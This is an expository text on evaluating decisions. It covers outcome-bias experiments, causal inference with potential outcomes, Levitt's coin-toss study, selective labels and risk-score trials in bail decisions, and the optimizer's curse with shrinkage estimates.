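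In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one story, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died from it. Over all the matched pairs of stories, success raised the rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions, and in 46% of the pairs they gave both the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer.

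The third experiment used gambles, so Baron and Hershey could also tell subjects what the rejected option would have paid. Forty subjects rated choices on a scale from −30 to +30. In one set of stories, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average.

| Choice | He receives | The other option would have paid | Actual shortfall | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
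| Gamble | $300 | $200 | $0 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | $0 | $200 | $200 | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | $200 | $300 | $100 | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 | 15.1 |

The man knows the same things in all four rows, so a judge who went by the evidence would rate the first two rows the same and the last two the same. In the last two rows he also receives the same amount, yet subjects rated his choice higher when the gamble he rejected would have paid nothing. Across all the gambles, a better result raised the rating by 9.9 points on average, and a worse result for the rejected option raised it by 5.0. Subjects therefore seem to have judged the choices partly by their actual shortfall.

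The subjects might have thought a "good decision" just means one that turns out well. Baron and Hershey checked this in a fourth experiment by asking 29 people whether the result should count. They analysed only the ratings of those who said it shouldn't, and still found a bias of only 2.9 points on the same 60-point scale.

In the fifth experiment, 111 students on a course about thinking and decision-making imagined another student drawing cards for both of them from either of two decks. Each of them would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other, the "mystery deck", was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a black card, but not after a red one, because a black card was evidence that the mystery deck had few red cards. Yet the students preferred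 the worse decision-maker, because that person had been luckier. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the other student choose for them in future and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery story with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat their own earlier answer. When the doctor made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

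Participants in the two studies differed on whether results should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said that results should not count. In the replication, participants answered the question on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was above 4, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, by 1.71 to 0.96, so they were biased by their own standard. Most of the others were doing what they thought they should. They may still have been mistaken, since the story stated the risk and the result gave no further information about it. But telling them that the result had influenced them would not be enough to change their minds.

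Baron and Hershey also acknowledge that people may not believe what an experimenter tells them about the decision-maker's knowledge. Someone who reads that a patient died might suspect that the doctor missed a warning sign. That would be sensible in a real hospital, but nothing in the story supports it.

### Responsibility when another option was better

Johnson and Rips (2013), in *Good Decisions, Good Causes*, tested whether a larger shortfall makes a larger difference to people's judgments. They kept the chosen option the same and changed the rejected one. In one story, Angie wants the flowers on her shrub to turn red, and she chooses a fertiliser that has a 50% chance of working. It works. The rejected fertiliser's chance of working varied from 10% to 90% between versions of the story. One group of 50 people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that Angie was responsible for the result,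 and another 50 rated whether she caused it. The table shows the averages for both groups combined.

| Chance of success with the rejected option | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.35 | 6.12 | 5.33 | 4.87 | 4.92 |

The ratings fall in the middle and hardly change at either end. They would fall steadily from left to right if they followed the difference between the two options. It mattered to people whether Angie had chosen the better fertiliser, but not how much better or worse it was.

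To test whether participants were only checking that her choice beat some alternative, Johnson and Rips gave 200 other people stories with a third option, which had a 10% chance of success. The chosen option always beat that one, but its average rating was still lower when the remaining option had a 70% chance (6.24) than when it had a 30% chance (6.83).

A final experiment makes these results harder to interpret as judgments about decisions. Johnson and Rips removed Angie from the story and asked 100 people how far the 50% fertiliser causes the flowers to turn red. The average rating was 6.58 when the other fertiliser had a 30% chance and 6.00 when it had a 70% chance. This difference is almost the same as before, although nobody in the story decides anything. Johnson and Rips suggest that people think of efficient causes as a little like agents. Alternatively, 50% may simply seem bigger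 next to 30% than next to 70%, which they consider unlikely but don't rule out. That explanation doesn't easily fit the first experiment, because 50% should also have seemed smaller next to 90% than next to 70%, but the ratings were about the same.

### Blame for missing an option nobody could identify

De Freitas and Johnson (2015), in *Behaviorist Thinking in Judgments of Wrongness, Punishment, and Blame*, asked how people judge someone who can't tell which option is best. In one story, a doctor picks one of three treatments for a patient with hearing problems. She believes each has a 70% chance of a full recovery, but the real chances are 70%, 50% and 30%. Each participant read only one of eight such stories, and the option chosen varied between participants.

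In the first experiment, the result was always bad, and participants rated how wrong the behaviour was or how much punishment it deserved. In the second, participants learned that the agent had done careful research, and the result was either good or bad. In the third, they also learned whether the agent intended to choose the best option. The last two experiments used a scale from extreme blame (1) to extreme praise (9).

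| Rating | 70% option | 50% option | 30% option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness (1 to 7) | 2.30 | 4.30 | 4.19 |
| Punishment (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Praise, good result (1 to 9) | 6.71 | 5.22 | 4.65 |
| Praise, bad result (1 to 9) | 4.37 | 3.25 | 2.97 |
| Praise, good intention (1 to 9) | 5.11 | 3.95 | 3.87 |
| Praise, bad intention (1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.11 | 2.78 |

The three treatments have the same expected change on the doctor's evidence, so participants who judged her by what she knew would rate her the same whichever she picked. If they judged her by the real chances, their ratings would differ about as much between the 50% and 30% options as between the 70% and 50% options. The actual ratings fit neither pattern, because participants were much harsher on the 50% option than on the 70% option, but none of the six differences between the 50% and 30% options was statistically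 significant.

De Freitas and Johnson conclude that people distinguish optimal choices from suboptimal ones but ignore how suboptimal a choice is. The averages support a slightly weaker claim. In five of the six rows, people were a little harsher on the 30% option than on the 50% option. On the 9-point scale, this difference was on average about a quarter of the difference between the optimal option and the 50% option. The statistical evidence that people treat the two suboptimal options the same is also modest. The data are about two to six times as likely if there is no difference as under the alternative that De Freitas and Johnson tested. They report the same pattern in a follow-up with three times as many people in each condition, who each judged several choices. It therefore seems safe to say that people grade suboptimal choices much less than the chances would justify, but not that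 they don't grade them at all.

The design also allows another explanation, which is that participants may have penalised the doctor for being wrong about the treatment she gave, not for missing the best one. She believes that every treatment has a 70% chance, so her belief about the treatment she gives is true only when she picks the 70% option. But De Freitas and Johnson found the same preference for optimal choices in another follow-up, where they told people that nobody could know the probabilities, which makes this explanation less likely.

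Another weakness is that the experiments excluded everyone who failed questions about the story. This removed about a quarter of the participants in the first two experiments and over a third in the last, leaving 256, 200 and 211. The exclusions were necessary, because someone who thinks the doctor knew the real chances is answering a different question, but the results therefore describe only the more careful readers.

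A later paper, *Optimality Bias in Moral Judgment* (De Freitas and Johnson 2018), found the effect whether the result was good, bad, inevitable or unknown. Outcome bias can't explain it when the result is unknown. The paper also found no sign that the effect depended on people assuming that the agent secretly knew the chances or had been negligent. De Freitas and Johnson propose that people expect others to act in the most efficient way available, and assign more blame when someone doesn't because the choice is harder to explain. Psychologists have also found this expectation of efficiency in infants.

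People do seem to distinguish between suboptimal options when the agent knows the chances. De Freitas and Johnson cite earlier work in which people predicted that someone ignorant of the chances would be equally likely to choose the 50% and 30% options, but that someone who knew the chances would not. These were predictions, not moral judgments, so they don't show that people would blame a knowledgeable doctor more for choosing the 30% treatment than the 50% one, though they probably would.

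If a hundred patients receive the 50% treatment instead of the 70% one, about 20 fewer recover. If they receive the 30% treatment, about 40 fewer recover. A hospital that recorded only whether its doctors chose the best treatment would not distinguish these two cases, although the second does twice the harm. Norcross argues for this reason that we should consider the size of a shortfall and not just whether it is zero.

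Judging Jill by whether she chose the drug that was in fact best would be worse still. Drug A would be certain to fail this test, and its shortfall of 4 would count the same as the shortfall of 110 from a drug that killed the patient. Drugs B and C would each have an even chance of passing, so a doctor who wanted above all to avoid being judged suboptimal would have a reason to gamble with John's life. Baron and Hershey recommend that when a decision turns out badly, we reconsider it from the point of view of the person who made it. For Jill, this means comparing 6 with −45, whatever she later learns about drugs B and C.

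## Estimating what the other options would have done

In the story about hearing treatments, the experimenters chose the success rates, 70% for one treatment and 50% for another. A real hospital has to estimate these rates from patients who have each had only one of the treatments.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes, which are the outcomes one case would have under each option. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) credits the framework to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with a treatment and Y(0) her outcome without it, where each outcome is 1 if she survives and 0 if she dies. The change the treatment brings about is Y(1) − Y(0). This is +1 if the treatment saves her, −1 if it kills her and 0 if it makes no difference.

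If she has the treatment, we see Y(1) but never Y(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Studying more patients doesn't remove it, because every new patient also has an outcome that we can't see. In this invented example, a doctor has treated two patients out of four:

| Patient | Y(1) | Y(0) | Change | Treated? | What we see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 1 | 0 | +1 | No | Dies |
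| Finn | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Survives |
| Gita | 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes | Dies |
| Hugo | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | Dies |

The treatment's average change over the four patients is zero, and for the two who had it the average is −0.5. It still looks very good, because half of the treated patients survive and none of the untreated ones do. That difference arises only because the doctor happened to treat the two who would have lived anyway.

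Hájek would object that if survival is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about whether Finn would have survived untreated. In that case, we can let Y(1) and Y(0) stand for a patient's chances of surviving with and without treatment, and the average change still makes sense.

### How random assignment recovers the average

Comparing treated with untreated patients mixes up two quantities:

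difference in survival = [average Y(1) of the treated − average Y(0) of the treated] + [average Y(0) of the treated − average Y(0) of the untreated].

The first bracket is the average change the treatment made for the people who had it. The second is how much better they would have done than the others even without it. In the example, these are −0.5 and +1, which add up to the misleading +0.5. Random assignment deals with the second bracket as follows.

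1. A coin toss or something like it decides who has the treatment, so nothing about the patients themselves can affect who gets it.
2. Apart from chance differences, the two groups are therefore alike in every respect, including the potential outcomes that nobody can see.
3. The second bracket is then zero on average, and the treated patients are typical of everyone in the trial.
4. The difference in survival between the groups is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average change for everyone.

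There are six ways to choose two of the four patients for treatment. The difference in survival is +0.5 in two of them, 0 in two and −0.5 in two, so it averages zero, which is the correct answer. A single draw can still be far off, so trials need many patients.

Even with randomisation, the calculation requires that treating one patient has no effect on another's outcome. That would be false for a vaccine, which can also protect unvaccinated people.

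When nobody assigned the options at random, we need two further assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among people who are alike in every respect we recorded, which option a person got is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The second, overlap, is that every such group includes some people who took each option.

Suppose a hospital has 100 mild cases and 100 severe ones. It treats 80 of the mild cases, and 90% of them survive, compared with 80% of the untreated mild cases. It treats only 20 of the severe cases, and 50% of them survive, compared with 40% of the untreated severe cases. Overall, 82% of treated patients and 48% of untreated patients survive, a difference of 34 points. But within each group the difference is only 10 points, which is the treatment's actual effect if severity was the only relevant thing the doctors considered. If they also avoided treating frail patients,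 and nobody recorded frailty, 10 points would be too high an estimate, and the hospital's data wouldn't reveal the error.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments for people awaiting trial in 2017. But such tools often come with other reforms, so it is hard to say how much of the fall they caused.

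### What an average leaves open

Suppose a very large trial shows that 70% of patients survive with a treatment and 60% without it. The average gain is 10 percentage points, but the trial doesn't show how the treatment affects each patient. It might save one patient in ten and make no difference to the rest, or it might save more than that and kill some who would have survived without it.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, sort people into four groups by what would happen to them under each of two decisions. For our patients, the groups are those who would survive either way, only with treatment, only without it, or not at all. Let s be the percentage who would survive either way. Then:

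- 70 − s would survive only with treatment, because 70% survive with it.
- 60 − s would survive only without treatment, because 60% survive without it.
- The rest, 100 − s − (70 − s) − (60 − s) = s − 30, would die either way.

None of these percentages can be negative, so s must be at least 30 and at most 60. The share whom the treatment would kill, 60 − s, can therefore be anything from 0 to 30%, and the share whom it would save, 70 − s, anything from 10 to 40%.

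| | If s = 60 | If s = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 60% | 30% |
| Survive only with treatment | 10% | 40% |
| Survive only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
| Die either way | 30% | 0% |

Both columns give 70% survival with treatment and 60% without, so no trial that measures only survival could distinguish them, however large it was.

For a doctor who wants as many survivors as possible and can't tell the patients apart, it doesn't matter which column is true. Treating everyone saves 10 more patients in every hundred than treating no one. (It would matter if her standard of value gave extra weight to deaths among people who would otherwise have lived.)

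It does matter when we look back at a single case. Suppose a patient had the treatment and died. If she would have lived without it, treating her had a shortfall of one life, and otherwise it had none. The 30% of patients who die when treated either are killed by the treatment or would have died anyway. The treatment kills none of them if s is 60 and all of them if s is 30, so the trial is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that this patient would have lived without it. For a treated patient who survived, the probability that the treatment saved her is between 10/70 (about 14%) and 40/70 (about 57%).

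Knowing more about the patients can narrow these ranges. Suppose half of them are women, who survive 90% of the time with treatment and 30% without. The men survive 50% of the time with treatment and 90% without. The overall survival rates are still 70% with treatment and 60% without, but by the same reasoning, the treatment would kill between 0 and 10% of the women and between 40 and 50% of the men, or between 20 and 30% of all patients. Treating only the women would keep 90% of all patients alive, 20 percentage points more than treating everyone, which had looked optimal.

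### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can't order randomly chosen people to quit their jobs or leave their partners. Even if they could make 500 of 1,000 married couples divorce, the result would mostly describe couples who had never considered it. The economist Steven Levitt wanted to study people on the verge of a change, so he invited them to let a coin decide. The figures below come from his 2016 working paper, *Heads or Tails*.

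Levitt recruited people through the podcast and blog of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series he co-writes, and through other websites and the press. Visitors to his website chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", answered a short survey and then tossed a virtual coin. Those who already seemed very likely or very unlikely to make the change saw a message that they had apparently made up their mind, but they could still toss the coin. About 165,000 people visited in a year and made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up.

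Levitt surveyed people again and received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed.

The coin influenced what people said they had done. The table shows how much more often people made the change when the coin favoured it (which I call heads) than when it favoured staying as they were.

| Questions | After two months | After six months |
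|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9 points | 21.1 points |
| Important, such as jobs and relationships | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Less important, such as diets and tattoos | 36.4 points | 29.5 points |

In Levitt's study, people who made an important change were about one point happier, on a scale from 1 to 10, than people who didn't. This doesn't show that the changes made them happier, because those who changed were, for example, younger and less likely to be married, and they probably differed in other ways that Levitt couldn't measure.

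The coin provides a fairer comparison, because it fell at random. Some participants would have made the change whatever the coin showed, and some would have stayed as they were whatever it showed. Others, whom we can call coin-followers, changed only if they got heads. Assume that nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the coin suggested, and that the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did. Any difference in average happiness between the heads group and the tails group must then come from the coin-followers, so

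average change for coin-followers = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Across all questions, this came to 0.48 points of happiness after six months. Only about 21% of people were coin-followers, so the heads group as a whole was about 0.1 points happier than the tails group.

The gain came entirely from the important questions, where the estimated effect after six months was about one standard deviation, or roughly two points on the scale. After two months it was positive but not statistically significant. The six-month estimates for quitting a job and breaking up were both very large and positive, but most estimates for single questions were too imprecise to be useful. For the less important questions, the effect was small, negative and not significant. In the published version of *Heads or Tails*,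 Levitt (2020) reports suggestive evidence of a small benefit for these questions too. He also found that people assigned to change by the coin toss were more likely to say later that they had decided correctly.

Levitt used the friends and relatives to check for biases. Participants who had followed the coin, judging by their friends' answers, were more likely to return the two-month survey than those who had not (about 86% against 80%). Levitt estimates that this difference may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. Participants also claimed to have followed the coin slightly more often than their friends reported (61.4% against 58.0%). False claims to have followed the coin would make the estimated effect on happiness too small, because they inflate the coin's apparent influence on behaviour, which is the number we divide by.

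It would be more damaging if people who got heads were especially likely to reply when they were happy, but Levitt found no sign of this. He couldn't check the main estimate against the friends' ratings because too few friends had replied to give a precise answer. The coin toss might also have affected happiness directly, for instance if people felt guilty about ignoring its result.

Even if the estimate is right, it describes only people who were undecided enough for a coin to sway them. On important questions, they were about 11% of the people who came to a website for the undecided. Levitt thinks these are the right people to study. If they had judged their prospects well, the two options should have been about equally good for them on average. Making the change turned out much better, which suggests that they had been too cautious, though he calls his results "merely suggestive".

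These results don't show that a contented employee should quit, or even that most of the coin-followers gained, since an average of two points could combine large gains with some serious losses. These people may also have cared more about something other than their happiness after six months. Someone who stays in a dull job to support her family may be less happy for it and still have chosen the better option by her own standard.

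### Mistakes that nobody can see

Levitt could survey people who had chosen either option, but in some situations one decision prevents us from ever seeing the outcome that matters. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go free until the trial. Suppose the judge cares only whether the person would come back to court.

| | Would return to court if released | Would not return if released |
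|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | Correct, and we see it | Mistake, and we see it |
| Judge detains | Mistake, but hidden | Correct, but hidden |

A person in jail can hardly miss a court date, so a judge who detained everyone would never make a visible mistake. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

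Released people with the same age and criminal record may be a poor guide to how the detained people would have behaved, because the judge may have based the decision to detain on information that isn't in the data. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, gives the examples of a gang tattoo and a show of remorse.

They also describe a better method, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used in 2018 in a court system that assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 don't return to court, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 don't return. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released, the extra 20 people account for the extra 8 failures, a failure rate of 40%. Being assigned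 the lenient judge has the same role as getting heads in Levitt's study.

We can't use this method to estimate what the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how such people would have behaved. They estimated that an algorithm choosing whom to release could cut either crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

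### A trial of giving a judge a risk score

Kleinberg's estimates assume that everyone follows the algorithm. In practice, courts give risk scores to judges, who can ignore them. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a randomised trial of giving judges these scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. They describe it as the first such trial in real courts.

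The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing. The judge received the score and the recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The first results cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year.

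| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no missed court date | 487 (51.64%) | 484 (51.05%) |
| Signature bond, missed a court date | 218 (23.12%) | 221 (23.31%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

The two columns are almost identical, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what people did afterwards. They found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

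We can't say how many mistakes the judge made, because we don't know how many of the 238 people in the first column who had to post cash bail would have returned to court on a signature bond. Even when someone pays cash bail and goes free, we don't learn what they would have done without it. The judge was wrong in 23.12% of cases if none of them would have returned, counting only the missed court dates, and in 48.36% if all of them would have.

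Ben-Michael and colleagues show that we can still measure how much the score changed the judge's rate of mistakes. Let q be the unknown percentage of people who would return to court on a signature bond. Random assignment makes q the same in both groups, apart from chance. Everyone who would return either got a signature bond, and we saw them return, or had to post cash bail unnecessarily. The unnecessary bails therefore make up q − 51.64 per cent of cases without the score and q − 51.05 per cent with it, an increase of 0.59 points whatever q is. Missed court dates after a signature bond also rose by 0.19 points, so the two kinds of mistake together rose by about 0.8 points, far too little to distinguish from chance.

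This argument requires the score to affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which is plausible if those people don't know whether the judge saw it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, using slightly updated data and a more refined estimate. They warn that the data are interim and present their results as an illustration of the method.

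They also asked whether the recommendations would have done better without the judge. Nobody in the trial was subject to the recommendation alone, so this comparison yields only a range. The number of mistakes can differ only because of cases where the judge and the recommendation disagree. In the group without the score, the judge accepted a signature bond in 195 cases where the recommendation was cash bail, and we know how those people behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond, and we don't know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The more of them who would have returned to court, the better the recommendation compares with the judge. These 89 cases are 9.4% of the group, so they can shift the comparison by at most 9.4 percentage points either way, and data from the other group narrow the range further.

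Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendation alone would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crimes than the judge made. In particular, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg's result, because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, while Kleinberg's algorithm was a much more flexible model.

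Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question whether the trial shows what would happen if judges always had the score. The trial's only judge saw the score in about half of the cases. People like to be consistent, so the judge might have ignored the score even when it was there. In one of their models, a judge follows the recommendation only after seeing one in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides scores half of the time will find no effect, although always providing them would have a large one. Giving the score in one case would then affect decisions in other cases, which breaks the assumption of no interference.

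This is a weakness of the design, but Raji and Liu support it with simulations rather than evidence about this judge. The judge didn't ignore the score completely, since the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it.

A similar trial in four Utah counties suggests that the effect also depends on how strict judges already are. In the 9,855 cases that Imai, Shin and colleagues analyse, judges released 18.3% of people without requiring cash bail when they didn't have the score and 23.6% when they did. The recommendation was usually milder than the judges' decisions in Utah and usually harsher in Wisconsin.

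To judge whether such decisions are good, Imai and colleagues have to assume unconfoundedness, because nobody assigned cash bail itself at random. The assumption is more believable here than usual because the Utah judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a person would do if released. Two people might each have a 40% chance of rearrest, but cash bail might lower one person's chance to 10% and raise the other's to 50%. Both would get the same score, even though requiring bail would be good in the first case and bad in the second.

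### Filling in outcomes that nobody saw

Developers update models much faster than anyone can run trials. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use an old trial to set limits on how well a new model would do. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that people trust a model more when it is more accurate, so its correct predictions do more good and its wrong ones do more harm.

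In their example, a patient has pneumonia. An earlier trial included one model that wrongly predicted bronchitis and another, with a precision of 0.8, that correctly predicted pneumonia. A new model with a precision of 0.7 also predicts pneumonia. The patient should do at least as well with the new model as with the one that predicted bronchitis, because the new model is right. She should do no better than with the model whose precision was 0.8, since doctors would trust the new one less. Averaging these limits over all the patients gives a range for the average outcome with the new model.

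In simulations, the ranges were narrower than those from earlier methods. Trial data can refute the assumptions but not confirm them. The assumptions would fail, for example, if a doctor who distrusts a model did the opposite of what it recommends, because a correct prediction would then do harm. The method works best when we eventually learn the right answer for every case, which is often possible for a diagnosis but not for someone whom a judge has detained.

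Developers who train a model on bail records have to decide how to handle cases where bail was denied, because the records don't show whether the person would have appeared in court if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of doing this, using 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of the people who were denied bail failed to appear in court, because they were held in jail.

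| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the records as they are | Detained people would have appeared if released |
| Count every detention as a failure to appear | Detained people would not have appeared |
| Leave out detained people | Judges detained people more or less at random |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judges, and everyone had some chance of release |
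| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released people | The measure of similarity captures what matters |

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each method. The predictions depended more on the method than on the type of model, although giving more weight to some released people gave almost the same predictions as leaving out the detained people. Testing the models on past cases doesn't show which method is right, because the outcomes of the detained people are missing from the test cases too.

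They suggest that assuming every detained person would have appeared, and then assuming none would have, could give lower and upper bounds. These bounds are exact for a simple failure rate. If a court releases 80 of 100 people and 8 of them fail to appear, the failure rate if it had released everyone would have been between 8% and 28%. For a model's prediction about one defendant, the bounds are only a rough check, because changing many outcomes at once can move a single prediction in either direction.

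The missing outcomes also create a legal problem. A defendant can produce evidence that she attended a hearing if a court's records wrongly say she missed it. But she has no comparable evidence against a model trained on the assumption that people like her would have missed hearings, because no one can show what those people would have done if a judge had released them.

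## Measuring how far a decision falls short of the best

To show that a decision was optimal and not just good, we have to compare its estimated value with that of every other option, including those that nobody took. An error in any one estimate can make the wrong option look best. The highest estimate also tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose the clinic manager has two equally good options. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. She picks the option with the higher estimate.

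The higher of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint of her two estimates is right on average, so the higher estimate is too high by half the average gap. For errors like these, the average gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so the higher estimate is about 0.56 too high on average.

With more options, the overestimate grows. The table gives Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

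| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

If the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 days of illness a month, the apparent best of ten equally good options would look about 15 days better than it is. A new option can raise the highest estimate even if that option is no better than the others.

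The curse doesn't depend on equal values or normal errors. Write e for an option's estimate and V for its true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Ben-Haim gives a short proof:

e(c) − V(c) ≥ e(c) − V(b) ≥ e(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because V(b) is at least V(c), and the second because e(c) is at least e(b). The last quantity is the error in the estimate for b, which averages zero. So the first quantity, the overestimate of the chosen option, averages at least zero.

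The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Suppose instead that three options have true values of −d, 0 and d. As d grows, the manager picks the best option more often and the overestimate shrinks. The third column below comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), who corrected an error in their original figures. The last two columns divide the overestimate into two parts.

| d | Chance of picking the best | Overestimate of the chosen option | Highest estimate minus true best value | True shortfall of the chosen option |
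|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

When d is 1, the manager is disappointed by 0.54 on average. She expects 0.22 more than even the best option could achieve, and she loses the other 0.32 by sometimes picking the wrong one.

The curse is weaker when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options. The estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is usually an overestimate. If the errors always match, the higher estimate is too high only half the time, and the curse disappears. The estimates for several plans to develop one oil field could share an error in this way if they all rely on the same guess about how much oil it holds. The shared error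 cancels out when we compare the plans, just as a fixed baseline does.

Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is a problem of excessive optimism about the result. Picking the highest estimate can still be a good policy. The optimism adds up over many decisions. If the manager makes a hundred separate choices, each between two equally good options, she will overestimate the total by about 56. Gelman compares the optimizer's curse to the winner's curse in auctions. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is likely to have underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

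### Bias in an estimated shortfall

We estimate a decision's shortfall by subtracting the estimated value of the chosen option from the highest estimated value of any option. If the agent chose without using our estimates, the estimate for the chosen option is right on average. But the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value of the best option, so the estimated shortfall is biased upward.

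Suppose an inspector reviews many clinics, each of which chose among three equally good options. If the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 10 days, she will report an average shortfall of 8.5 days, even though every clinic's decision was optimal.

The bias is in the opposite direction if the manager chose by the same estimates that we use to judge her. She picked the option with the highest estimate, so her estimated shortfall is always zero, but her true shortfall averages 0.32 in the middle row of the table above.

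A simple precaution is to use one set of data to find the option that looks best and another to compare that option with the one the manager chose. Selecting the option this way doesn't bias the comparison. The comparison may still understate the shortfall, because the option that looked best in the first set may not be the best. But an underestimate is often more useful than an overestimate, because it lets us say that the decision fell short by at least about that much on average.

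### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates with some scepticism by combining them with what we expected beforehand. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, and m is the average value of options of this kind, the corrected estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m),

where

w = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the error).

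The variance is the square of the standard deviation. A very precise estimate has a w close to 1 and hardly changes, while a very noisy one shrinks most of the way to m.

Suppose that options like the clinic's prevent 100 days of illness on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A rough model predicts that a new appointment system would prevent 130 days, with an error of 20. A careful pilot study suggests that evening opening would prevent 120, with an error of 5.

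| Option | Estimate | Error | w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment system | 130 | 20 | 100/500 = 0.2 | 106 |
| Evening opening | 120 | 5 | 100/125 = 0.8 | 116 |

The correction reverses the ranking, because most of the appointment system's apparent advantage is likely to be error. If both errors had been the same size, the correction would have reduced the gap between the options but kept their order.

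This removes the curse because the corrected estimate is the average true value of options with that estimate. If we pick the option with the highest corrected estimate, we should expect its true value to equal that estimate on average. The gap between two corrected estimates is also a fair estimate of the difference in true value between those two options. The shortfall from the truly best option may be larger, because a third option could be the best.

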